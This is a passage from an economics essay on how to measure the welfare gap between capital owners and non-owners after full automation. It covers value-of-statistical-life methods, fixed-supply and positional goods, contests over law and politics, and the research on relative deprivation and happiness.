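His VSL grows 4 percentage points a year faster than hers, but 3 of those points arise because money loses value to him faster than it does to her. His lifetime utility therefore grows 1 percentage point a year faster than hers, and after twenty years the ratio of his to hers is about 21 per cent higher.

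The formula gives the change in the ratio of the two people's welfare. The welfare gap is a difference, so measuring it also requires a guess about their starting levels. If she begins with 100 units of lifetime utility and he begins with 150, the gap grows from 50 units to 148 in twenty years. If his VSL grew by 7 per cent a year instead of 9, the gap would shrink from 50 units to 42. If both lives improved by 3 per cent a year, the ratio would stay at 1.5 while the gap grew to 90.

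Comparing owners with non-owners can avoid a major problem with the estimate for the whole country, where uncertainty about interest rates can turn a fivefold gain into a loss. If both groups can hold the same government bonds and save freely, the interest rates cancel, and only growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) affects the ratio between them.

### VSL at different incomes

The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Its VSL estimates average $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which uses surveys of what people would pay for safety, finds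 an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

Studies that follow one population over time tend to find higher elasticities. Costa and Kahn's estimate is 1.5 to 1.7. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, estimated VSL in Taiwan for every year from 1982 to 1997 and found that it rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60 per cent. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity between about 2 and 5. But workers' choice of jobs affects the VSL that researchers calculate for them. After correcting for this, Hammitt and colleagues estimated an elasticity between 0.65 and 0.91. Costa and Kahn's estimate could have the same problem.

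These elasticities provide a rough check on the approach. When someone's income and spending rise by 1 per cent, VSL rises by ε per cent, where ε is the elasticity, and the marginal utility of a dollar falls by θ per cent. Lifetime utility therefore rises by about ε minus θ per cent. A richer person is better off only if ε is greater than θ, and Hammitt and colleagues note that standard theory normally requires this. Log utility (θ = 1) and an American elasticity of 0.6 would absurdly imply that someone with 100 times a non-owner's income has less than a sixth of the non-owner's lifetime utility.

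So either the low elasticities are wrong, or θ is well below most estimates, or rich and poor people differ in ways that a single utility function leaves out. The low elasticities seem most likely to be wrong, because people who can afford to avoid dangerous work are hard to study this way. Costa and Kahn could not detect reliable extra pay for risk among college graduates, who seldom do dangerous work. In a wage study that Hammitt and colleagues cite, the elasticity falls from about 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 1.2 for the highest-paid tenth. Even an elasticity of 1.2 allows θ to be only slightly above 1, the value for log utility, and 1.2 is below Groom and Maddison's central estimate of θ for Britain.

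No published series seems to track VSL separately for rich and poor people. In 2022 Hammitt and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had followed any population's VSL over time. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) explains that the American government uses the same VSL for everyone. Supporters say this practice respects people's equality, but it also means that official values can't be used to measure a difference between owners and non-owners. *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously* (Courard-Hauri and Lauer, 2015) did, however, work towards a metric that compares groups' utility functions through the values they place on life.

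Capital owners who live on dividends have no wages to study. After full automation, most non-owners might not have any either, and machines would do the dangerous jobs. Researchers would then have to rely on what people pay for safer cars and better medical care, or ask them directly about small risks. They would also need to start collecting data before full automation, since they couldn't recover the earlier figures later.

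Even good data would leave a wide margin of error. *The Value of Statistical Life* combines six reviews of VSL research into a central estimate of $7.0 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. If a study started a twenty-year period with the right figure but ended it with $11.2 million instead of $7.0 million, it would overstate utility growth by about 2.4 percentage points a year. The true difference between the owner and non-owner in the example was only 1 point. An error that affected both groups equally would cancel out, but researchers might have to use surveys for one group and wages for the other.

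### When saving gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that people can borrow and save as much as they like, but many non-owners can't. Suppose a woman expects her transfer to rise quickly and wants to borrow against it, but no bank will lend to her. The value of a dollar to her might fall by 5 per cent a year. The formula would put the fall at only 2 per cent, which is the 3 per cent interest on her savings account minus her time preference of 1 per cent, and so would overstate the growth of her lifetime utility by 3 points a year. In the example above, her lifetime utility would not be growing, and the owner's would be growing 4 per cent a year faster than hers instead of 1 per cent.

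The saving condition also fails if owners enjoy being rich. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) sets out a saving rule for people who get pleasure from holding wealth as well as from spending it. A dollar saved then brings enjoyment as well as interest. If that enjoyment is worth 2 cents a year, the owner keeps saving even though the value of a dollar to him is falling 2 percentage points faster than the interest rate implies. The formula would put growth in his lifetime utility at 4 per cent when the true figure was 2 per cent, so his life would actually be improving more slowly than the non-owner's.

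People also move between groups. Trammell points out that young workers save with their own middle age in mind, when most will be richer, so their saving is weak evidence of how the next generation of young workers will live. Similarly, a non-owner who expects to become an owner may save very little. Her saving would reflect how much she expects to value money as an owner, so the formula would probably understate how fast life was improving for non-owners as a group.

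The formula could be much less accurate if full automation arrived suddenly. Suppose nobody expects it, θ is 2, and an owner's spending jumps from 100 times to 10,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With the utility function 1 − 1/c, his yearly utility rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, or by about 1 per cent. But an extra dollar is now worth 10,000 times less to him, so his VSL rises about 10,000-fold. Because earlier interest rates would not have reflected the unexpected change, the formula would count almost the whole rise in VSL as a rise in utility. If a non-owner unexpectedly lost her wage, her VSL would fall partly because each dollar had become more valuable to her, so the formula would exaggerate her loss. Both errors would make the welfare gap seem to widen more than it had.

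If the change were gradual and expected, interest rates would rise and the formula could work. Starting the measurement just after a shock would also avoid the error, but it would miss the change researchers most want to measure.

The method gives death a utility of zero, which avoids the arbitrary starting points of other utility scales. But the value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on everything that makes people want to stay alive. A miserable non-owner with two small children may be willing to pay a lot for safety. If owners had fewer people depending on them, comparing the two groups' VSLs would make the owners' lives look worse than they were.

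Lifetime utility also includes the length of life, so the formula can in principle reflect a treatment that lets only owners live to 1,000, but time preference greatly reduces the effect. At 1 per cent a year, 80 more years at constant utility count as about 55, and 1,000 more years count as about 100, so the owner's extra centuries would less than double his measured lifetime utility. With no time preference, they would multiply it by 12.5.

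### Jones and Klenow's measure and life-satisfaction surveys

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one number, expressed as an equivalent change in consumption, without tracking saving or VSL over time. The measure still needs an estimate of VSL to value a year of life relative to death, so it depends partly on evidence from danger pay. *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* (Bunker, 2016) reports that, by Jones and Klenow's measure, living standards grew by 3 per cent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, compared with 2 per cent on the conventional measure. At 3 per cent, living standards double in about 24 years instead of 36.

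The same idea could be used to express the welfare gap in money. Suppose an owner spends $4 million a year and lives to 84, while a non-owner spends $1 million a year and lives to 80. Assume they have equal leisure, utility is logarithmic in spending, and each year of the non-owner's life is worth 5 units of utility compared with death. If they lived equally long, their lives would be equally good if the owner's spending fell to $1 million a year. Because the owner lives four years longer, it would have to fall to about $790,000.

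Jones and Klenow's approach works best for comparing owners and non-owners alive at the same time, because they face the same prices. Comparing 2025 with 2045 requires a figure for real consumption, which brings back the problem of wholly new goods. The approach also requires the researcher to choose a utility function, which largely determines how much the owner's extra spending counts toward welfare.

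Life-satisfaction surveys also avoid prices, and researchers can easily ask rich and poor people the same question every year. *Don't Produce, Be Happy* (Lane 2026) describes the scale behind the World Happiness Report, on which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, with 10 being the best life they can imagine for themselves. The American average has fallen by about 4 per cent since 2014. But people's idea of the best possible life may change when new goods appear. A non-owner who answers 6 in both 2025 and 2045 may have gained nothing, or she may have gained a great deal and come to imagine a better life than she could before. If owners get new goods first, her idea of the best possible life may also come from watching them.

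## Goods in fixed supply and goods valued for rank

Economic growth can increase the supply of food, medicine and computing power, but not of natural beach. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (1976) that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. Lee (2016) gives two of Hirsch's examples in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*. Every American family could have a car, but they can't all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard.

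After full automation, non-owners could therefore have plenty of almost everything and still fall further behind owners in a few things that matter a great deal. Hirsch called these positional goods. Claassen (2009), in *Scarcity*, notes that the term covers both goods people want as a sign of distinction and goods that run short because other people are using them. Lawyers and weapons differ from both, because people pay for them in order to win a conflict.

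A simple way to tell these goods apart is to imagine that everyone's amount doubles. Every family would be better off with twice as many days on a natural beach, but nobody can make more natural beach, so it is a fixed-supply good, like land in central Paris, paintings by Vermeer and the time of a particular singer. If everyone at a party wore a watch that cost twice as much, nobody would look richer than before, because an expensive watch is mostly a positional good, valued for how it compares with other people's. If both sides in a lawsuit hired twice as many lawyers, neither would be more likely to win. Lawyers are contest goods, as are weapons and political advertising. Unlike positional goods, contest goods affect even people who don't care about status, such as a tenant whose landlord hires a better lawyer than hers.

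### A place at Harvard

A place at a famous university is hard to classify because students want it for several reasons. Harvard takes about 1,650 new undergraduates a year. If it opened a hundred more campuses with equally good teaching, students who wanted the teaching would gain, so for them a place is a good in fixed supply. Students who wanted a degree that few others have, or an advantage over other job applicants, would gain nothing, because many more people could get the same degree. Existing graduates would lose some of their distinction.

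Under full automation, AI tutors could make excellent teaching plentiful, and competition for jobs would matter less if wages were a small part of income. A place at Harvard would still bring distinction and the chance to make friends with owners' children. If Harvard auctioned its places, owners' children would probably get nearly all of them. If it used an exam, rich families could spend more on preparation, but a non-owner's child with a good AI tutor might do almost as well.

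### Sharing out a fixed stock

Suppose a coast has 100,000 weeks of beachfront accommodation to rent each year, and everyone spends 1 per cent of their budget on it. After full automation, total spending is a hundred times as large, but non-owners' share of that spending has fallen from 60 per cent to 5 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's spending | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
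| Non-owners' spending | $6 billion | $50 billion |
| Price of a week at the beach | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Weeks that non-owners get | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Weeks that owners get | 40,000 | 95,000 |

Non-owners spend about eight times as much on the beach as before, but the price has risen a hundredfold, so they get one twelfth as many weeks. Growth in total spending doesn't help them because it raises budgets and the price in the same proportion. If everyone spends the same fraction of their budget on a fixed stock, each group's share of the stock equals its share of total spending.

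Non-owners' loss is absolute as well as relative. A non-owner who used to spend twelve days a year by the sea and now spends one would miss the other eleven even if she had never heard of the owners.

Falling marginal utility narrows the welfare gap in ordinary goods only because non-owners get more of them, whereas they get fewer days at the beach. If the utility from x days is 1 − 1/x, a non-owner's utility falls from 0.92 to 0. An owner's utility is always below 1, so his lead over her in this one good was at most 0.08 before and could be almost 1 afterwards.

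The effect on her whole life depends on how important such goods are to her. Suppose utility is logarithmic in both ordinary and fixed-supply goods, which makes people spend a constant fraction of their budget on each. To make up for losing eleven-twelfths of her fixed-supply goods, she would need this much more of everything else:

| Share of her budget spent on fixed-supply goods | Ordinary goods she needs, compared with before |
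|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 times as much |
| 5% | 1.14 times as much |
| 20% | 1.86 times as much |
| 50% | 12 times as much |

In the beach example, non-owners' budgets grow 8.3-fold. If the prices of ordinary goods stay the same and fixed-supply goods take a fifth of their budgets or less, that is far more than non-owners need to be as well off as they were before full automation. But if fixed-supply goods take half, they end up worse off. It would also be harder to compensate someone already close to the utility ceiling for ordinary goods.

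Owners may not spend the same fraction of their budgets on beaches as everyone else. If they soon got bored and spent a tenth of the fraction that non-owners spend, non-owners would get 34 per cent of the weeks instead of 5 per cent. If the beach were a luxury and owners spent twice the fraction that non-owners spend, non-owners would get 2.6 per cent.

Particular places and the space near them are scarce, but land in general is not especially so. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while taking no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City. The Forethought essay includes restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets among the goods that may stay scarce. A lane that only capital owners can afford takes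 space from everyone else, however good cars become.

### Houses, cars and holidays

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, you have a 4,000-square-foot house and other people have 6,000 square feet. In the other, you have 3,000 and they have 2,000. Frank says most people choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday while others get six and two weeks while others get one, he says most choose the four weeks. He concludes that houses are more positional than holidays, so people spend too much on houses and take too little time off, much as rival countries spend too much on weapons.

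Frank also argues that this kind of spending spreads downwards. When top earners build bigger houses, people slightly less rich want bigger ones too, and then so do the people below them. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, which he says is more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. Cheaper mortgages could explain part of this growth. Competition for better schools may also explain some of it, since Frank notes that a family that doesn't keep up with local spending on housing may have to send its children to below-average schools.

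Trying to keep up with richer people can also harm shared goods. *Veblen effects and broken windows in an environmental OLG model* (Blampied, Cafferata and Davila-Fernandez, 2025) models people who judge their consumption against that of a richer group. When the richer group spends more, the others consume more to keep up and put less money into protecting the environment.

Surveys broadly support Frank's distinction, though less clearly for houses. The best-known is Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's, from 1998. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that 48 per cent of respondents preferred a lower income that was higher than other people's, but only 20 per cent would give up a week of holiday to have more holiday than others. *Mea Culpa*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes other findings, including that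 attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional items in 1998 and that health and safety were among the least positional in a second survey in 2005.

Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, put similar questions to 1,119 Americans, about half of whom answered for an imagined grandchild, and added an option for people who care about equality. In one version of the housing question, respondents could have 1,500 square feet when the average was 1,650, or 1,350 when the average was 1,200, or, as the equality option, 1,350 when the average was also 1,350.

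| | More, but below average | Less, but above average | Less, but equal to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT score (university admission test) | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| Income | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| House | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Apartment | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| Holiday | 42% | 25% | 34% |

Only a quarter of respondents gave up space to have a bigger house than other people, which is no more than the share who gave up days of holiday to have more than others. But another 38 per cent gave up the same amount of space to have a house the same size as other people's. When a survey offers only two options, some people may choose the positional one because they dislike being behind others, even if they don't want to be ahead. The high figure for SAT scores makes sense because a score is useful mainly for getting into university ahead of other applicants.

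Results from Europe are similar. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, found that Swedes cared a lot about relative income and relative spending on cars, but not about relative leisure or car safety. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany and let them say they had no preference. About 33 per cent chose the positional answer for income, 25 per cent for leisure and 16 per cent for debt. For most items, people who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the positional answer, which suggests the questions measure concern about rank.

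Those figures show how many people care about rank, but not how much. To measure that, Alpizar and colleagues gave 325 Costa Rican students a series of choices in which being ahead became steadily more expensive. On average, about 45 per cent of the benefit of a little extra income came from moving up relative to other people. The median share was between 50 and 75 per cent for cars and housing, and below 25 per cent for holidays and insurance. For income, though, 44 per cent of the students cared very little about relative position, while 31 per cent cared about almost nothing else.

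If half the benefit of a bigger house comes from comparison and every house grows by 1,000 square feet, each family gains only as much as it would from 500 extra square feet if other houses stayed the same. So if growth brought bigger houses to everyone, the lives of people who don't own capital would improve less than the extra space suggests. Better medicine would lose much less of its value if everyone got it, since people care little about being healthier than their neighbours.

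People may care more about rank as they get richer, as Hirsch expected. In Mageli's survey, people who considered incomes of around $8,000 a month were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose the positional answer than people who considered incomes of around $2,000. But considering larger houses made no such difference, and people who considered higher SAT scores were less likely to choose the positional answer.

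All these choices are hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing to be ahead. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people earn real money by doing a task and can spend it on digital decals, which their peers can see but which have no other use. A reader of the Overcoming Bias post suggested looking at immigration. Many migrants accept a lower rank in a rich country for a higher income, which suggests that absolute income matters a great deal to them, although some may still compare themselves with people at home.

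### Lawyers, weapons and other contests

When food becomes plentiful, its price falls and people on small budgets can buy enough of it, but there may be no amount of a contest good that is enough.

Suppose a tenant and her landlord each buy 10 hours of legal work, and her chance of winning equals her share of the total hours. One more hour would raise her chance from 50 per cent to 52.4. If legal work becomes ten times as plentiful and each side buys 100 hours, one more hour would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. Each hour is then worth about a tenth as much, but they buy ten times as many, so they spend about as much on lawyers as before. In the Forethought essay, Trammell treats this as the natural central case for goods whose value depends on a person's share of the total.

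Spending on a contest good can also shrink or grow as the good becomes plentiful. Trammell suggests that once both sides have good enough lawyers, the evidence may decide the case and further legal work may be useless. In war, by contrast, armies could become so large that the weaker side can no longer win by luck, and the bigger one nearly always wins. An extra unit would then stay just as valuable however many both sides have, and weapons could take a growing share of the economy. Trammell's other examples include marketing, hacking, cybersecurity, religious and political campaigning, and beauty products.

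A standard formula puts the non-owner's chance of winning at

c^k/(c^k + C^k),

where c is her spending, C is the owner's spending, and k measures how decisive money is.

| Owner's spending compared with hers | Money matters little (k = ½) | Chance equals share of spending (k = 1) | Money is decisive (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 33% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | 9% | 1% | 0.0001% |

Her chances depend only on the ratio between the two budgets. If both grow a hundredfold, she is as likely to lose as before. If the ratio falls, her chances improve, even if the gap in dollars widens. When k is 1, she has an 11 per cent chance of winning if the owner spends eight times as much as she does, and a 20 per cent chance if the owner spends four times as much, however large the sums. Cheap AI lawyers could also lower k. If both sides' lawyers found every relevant precedent, the landlord would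 gain little by spending more.

### Buying political influence

The most serious contest is over political power, because whoever holds it sets taxes, property rights and transfers. A non-owner might lose her flat in a lawsuit, but if non-owners lose a political fight over the size of their transfers, they could have to cut back a little on everything. Falling spending at the bottom widens the welfare gap far more than rising spending at the top.

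Zvi Mowshowitz would happily let other people own galaxies, but he thinks the good argument against inequality is that the rich can turn money into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who lists three ways they can do this: tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying up news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't do these things. He now says that all three have happened, though he thinks most such billionaires still just want to work on their gadgets.

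The evidence is mixed on how much political influence money buys. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the views of richer people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect. But other researchers found that the rich and the middle agreed on about nine-tenths of these questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, a much smaller advantage than the original result suggests. This research counted people at about the 90th percentile of income as rich, so it shows little about billionaires.

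Money buys access to politicians. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the group described the visitors as donors rather than only as constituents. A meeting doesn't guarantee a legislator's vote, but a non-owner who can't get a meeting has no chance to argue her case in person.

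Winning elections with money seems harder. The economist Steven Levitt studied American congressional elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once and found that extra campaign spending changed very few votes. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and won only American Samoa. When both sides already advertise heavily, further spending may be nearly useless, as in Trammell's court case. Non-owners would also have most of the votes, which owners can't legally buy.

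These results come from a world in which political spending is small compared with what is at stake, and they may not hold when owners have much more to lose. If a proposed tax would take $5 trillion a year from owners, spending 1 per cent of that to fight it would come to $50 billion, about three times the total cost of the 2024 American federal election. Owners could also buy television networks or the AI systems that people ask for political advice, which work differently from campaign advertising.

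Trammell and Patel discuss a more extreme danger, that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress a revolution without any popular support. According to one theory, democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers, who could easily organise. If so, democracy might not survive once nobody needs their work. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may remain widespread. Their example is an angry worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They hope society can find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say. This is possible, but it is a much less secure basis for non-owners' influence than employers' need for workers.

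### How much substitutes and other kinds of status could help

Lee calls Hirsch's view needlessly gloomy, and history partly supports this, since people have repeatedly found ways around shortages. Farming has come to need less and less land, and energy has come in turn from animals, coal, oil, natural gas and the sun. Trammell argues that if a good in fixed supply took a large share of world income, inventors could earn enormous sums by creating a substitute that even a few buyers would accept for their last few units.

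Dubai has already built an artificial island with many kilometres of beach. If substitutes like this met nine-tenths of the demand for fixed-supply goods, a non-owner who would have spent 20 per cent of her budget on those goods might spend 2 per cent. She would then need only 5 per cent more of everything else to make up for losing eleven-twelfths of the originals, compared with 86 per cent without substitutes. Substitutes could therefore remove most of the loss for people who want a beach, but they wouldn't help someone who wants the real *Mona Lisa*. Inventions also wouldn't give either side an advantage in a contest if both could use them.

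Fixed-supply goods also seem to account for only a small share of spending today. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, and mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP. At a 5 per cent share, the loss in the beach example would be worth about an eighth of a non-owner's ordinary consumption, which a few years of rapid growth could make up. But the 5 per cent figure is a poor measure of what people would pay for beaches and historical objects, because much of it comes from oil, farmland and the like. The share may also rise, so the figure is reassuring mainly about the years just after full automation.

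For positional goods, people can create new kinds of rank. If 1,000 people compete only over wealth, ten can be in the top ten. If they divide into fifty clubs of twenty, for chess, gardening, singing and so on, 500 can be in a top ten. Frank finds that local rank matters most and that people far away are usually irrelevant, which gives this some support. If that stays true, owners' mansions would barely affect a non-owner who never sees them. Joining a club would help her less if she followed owners online, or if richer members also won the gardening prizes. Being good at chess also wouldn't get her a week at the beach or a better lawyer.

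Very rich people may also lose interest in scarce luxuries. In the Forethought essay, Trammell expects them to compete for these at first by bidding up their prices, as many do now. But they can also gain status by owning admired businesses, such as sports teams, famous restaurants and rocket companies, or by moving up the list of the world's richest people. Wealth would gradually concentrate among those who prefer to seek status in these other ways, since they save the most.

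This could help non-owners a great deal. If owners received 95 per cent of income but reinvested nearly all of it, as in the earlier example about designing new goods, non-owners would still do about 51 per cent of all spending. In the beach example, they would get 51,000 weeks a year instead of 5,000, a loss of about 15 per cent from their original 60,000 instead of 92 per cent. This would hold even if an owner bought the hotels as an investment, as long as he kept renting out the rooms. The benefit would last only while owners continued to reinvest, and they could start spending more at any time.

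Competition through investment does nothing to limit owners' political power, however, and may increase it. Trammell's examples of assets that bring status include media outlets, and he suggests that Elon Musk bought Twitter partly for status. An owner who buys the most influential newspaper instead of the best beach leaves more beach for everyone else but gains more say over what they read about taxes and transfers.

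## Whether people mind the wealth of others

A non-owner could have a good flat, excellent health and a cheap AI lawyer, and still feel deprived whenever she thought about the owners. How deprived she felt would depend on whom she compared herself with and how she interpreted the difference. Economists have an index of relative deprivation, but forecasts for a richer world based on it are almost the opposite of those based on utility.

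### Adding up the gaps

Yitzhaki treats each unit of income as something a person either has or lacks. Lacking a unit adds more to a person's deprivation when more people have it, as with the promotions in Runciman's example. If nine people have an income of 1 and one person has an income of 11, each of the nine lacks 10 units that one person in ten has. Her deprivation is therefore 10 × 1/10, or 1. The richest person's deprivation is 0, so the average is 0.9.

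Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen's Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, write the same index as a sum. In a group of n people, the deprivation of person i is

D_i = (1/n) · Σ (y_j − y_i),

where y is income and the sum covers everyone richer than she is. Yitzhaki proved that a group's average deprivation always equals its mean income times its Gini coefficient. In the example, the mean is 2 and the Gini coefficient is 0.45, which gives 0.9 again.

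Now suppose growth multiplies every income by 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average deprivation | 0.9 | 90 |
| Gap in utility between rich and poor (θ = 2) | 0.91 | 0.0091 |

The Gini coefficient stays the same because it depends only on ratios, and the richest person still has 11 times as much as the others. The index rises a hundredfold because it counts the gaps in dollars. It assumes that people mind a $1 million gap a thousand times as much as a $1,000 gap, even if they could hardly use the extra money. The utility gap falls a hundredfold because the formula assumes that marginal utility falls quickly and that nobody cares what anyone else has. With log utility, the gap would stay at 2.4.

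The index also implies that one person with $1 trillion more than a non-owner causes her as much deprivation as a thousand people who each have $1 billion more. But the thousand billionaires are far worse for her if she minds how many people are ahead of her, while the trillionaire is far worse if she minds how far ahead the richest person is. So the effect of full automation on felt deprivation depends on which comparisons people make and how much these hurt.

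### Neighbours and colleagues

In 2005 the economist Erzo Luttmer published a study of whether Americans are less happy when their neighbors earn more. It used interviews between 1987 and 1994 with 8,944 adults living as couples, and compared their happiness with average earnings in their local area, which had about 100,000 people. Luttmer predicted local earnings from residents' industries and occupations, which made it less likely that a local event had affected both earnings and happiness.

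Luttmer found that people with richer neighbours were less happy than people with the same income and poorer neighbours. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Luttmer (2005)*, gives the estimate as −0.21 for the logarithm of local earnings. If that is in points on the survey's seven-point scale, doubling the neighbours' earnings would lower a person's happiness by about 0.15 points. This is small, but Luttmer found that a rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. The effect was strongest among people who often socialised with their neighbours.

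Later evidence is less clear. *Where the streets have no name* linked Americans' survey answers about happiness to census and tax data for areas of the same kind and for smaller zip codes. People's own income affected their happiness, but other local incomes did not. Researchers in the Netherlands studied a lottery that pays out by postcode, so chance decides whose neighbours get rich. People living near winners were no less happy, but they bought more cars.

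The evidence about colleagues is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of every Californian state employee on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random group of staff at three University of California campuses about the site, and a few days later asked everyone on those campuses about their jobs. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 per cent to nearly half.

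Job satisfaction fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. These averages include many people who never opened the site. If the email affected only those who opened the site because of it, its effect on their plans to leave was about 3.6 times as large. Employees paid more than the median were no more satisfied than before.

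The employees' rank in the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap, and the lowest-paid quarter suffered most of the harm. This is evidence against Yitzhaki's index, which depends on the size of income gaps, and it is fairly encouraging for non-owners. If people mainly mind their rank, an owner whose wealth grows from $10 billion to $10 trillion causes a non-owner little further distress, because he was already richer than her.

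But only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and most had secure jobs at a university. The experiment also measured how people felt within days of learning about their colleagues' pay. Some may have stopped minding after a few months, or asked for a raise.

### Growth and average happiness

If people care mainly about relative income, growth that makes everyone richer should do little for average happiness. Easterlin proposed this in 1974 to explain why richer people tend to be happier than poorer people at any one time, while average happiness seems not to rise as a country gets richer. A simple version of the idea is

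u = ln c − a · ln C,

where c is a person's own spending, C is the average spending of the people she compares herself with, and a measures how much comparison matters. If a is 1, a hundredfold rise in everyone's spending adds nothing to utility. If a is 0.45, the average for income that Alpizar and colleagues found among Costa Rican students, it adds 2.5 units instead of 4.6.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as the difference between rich and poor people within a country would suggest. This is hard to explain if people care only about their position within their own country. Easterlin and colleagues replied that the relevant evidence is the trend over ten years or more, and that countries with faster growth do not become happier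 faster. They pointed to China, where income per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010 with no overall rise in life satisfaction.

They blamed the Chinese result partly on unemployment and a weaker safety net, which would be a warning for non-owners even if nobody envied anyone. In the United States, well-being has declined for decades despite strong growth, according to Brookings' *The paradox of unhappy growth* (2026). Comparison with the average can explain why happiness stays flat when all incomes rise together, but not why it falls. A typical family's happiness could fall if top incomes raised the average faster than the family's own income grew, or for reasons unrelated to money.

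Under Easterlin's explanation, comparison also need not change the welfare gap between owners and non-owners. If both groups compare themselves with the same average, they lose the same amount of utility, so the gap is as wide as it would be without any comparison.

### Unequal places

If people compare themselves with everyone in their society, they should be less happy in more unequal places. By Yitzhaki's index, average deprivation in a country with an average income of $50,000 is $15,000 if the Gini coefficient is 0.3 and $25,000 if it is 0.5.

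Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett drew wide attention to the harms of inequality with their 2009 book *The Spirit Level*. In Prospect's *In defence of equality*, they attribute many health and social problems to the stress of status differences rather than to material conditions. Some reviews supported a link between inequality and poor mental health. One, described in *The association between income inequality and adult mental health*, combined 12 studies and found a 19 per cent higher risk of depression in more unequal populations. Another review found a very weak link with mental health problems in general.

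In November 2025 Nicolas Sommet and colleagues published a much larger analysis in *Nature*, covering 168 studies and more than 11 million people. The blog Conversable Economist quotes their summary in *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026). On average, people in more unequal places were no less happy or satisfied with their lives, and the estimated effect was practically zero. Some studies found worse mental health in these places, but small studies with large effects were over-represented, and correcting for this reduced the link to almost nothing. They also checked their results against Gallup surveys of more than two million people in over 150 countries.

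An earlier study avoids some of the problems of comparing whole countries, which differ in many other ways. In *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, Sommet and Elliot (2022) combined local Gini coefficients with answers from more than 13,000 Americans. They also followed three further groups of more than 3,000 people over time. They used a statistical test that can show an effect is too small to matter, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The effects of inequality on happiness and health were equivalent to zero.

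The results behind the *Nature* averages varied. Inequality was associated with lower well-being where inflation was high and with higher well-being where inflation was low. It was also linked to worse mental health in studies of people with lower average incomes. Sommet and colleagues conclude that inequality makes other troubles worse but does not cause unhappiness by itself. If so, owners' wealth should harm a non-owner with a secure and generous transfer much less than one who worries about paying rent.

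Stats and Society's *The inequality book that shaped a decade is coming apart* accepts the findings but notes that the underlying research is observational and can't establish cause in either direction. Better job prospects in unequal places, for example, might hide a real harm from inequality. A reader of the article adds an argument from the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle that even a link between inequality and harm would not have proved envy. If utility is the logarithm of income, two people with incomes of 2 each have an average utility of 0.69, while two people with incomes of 1 and 3 average 0.55, even if they never meet.

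The analysis is good evidence that how deprived people feel doesn't depend on something like Yitzhaki's index for their whole country. But it can't rule out that people would be distressed by much greater inequality than any country has today. Trammell and Patel expect the Gini coefficient to approach 1 after full automation unless there is heavy redistribution.

### Whom people compare themselves with

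The California experiment and the *Nature* analysis are compatible if people compare themselves with colleagues and take little notice of national statistics. Among new users of the pay website at the Los Angeles campus, 87 per cent looked up people in their own department, and about a quarter looked up well-known employees. Card and colleagues also found signs that professors compare themselves with others across the campus, while other staff seem to compare themselves with people in their department.

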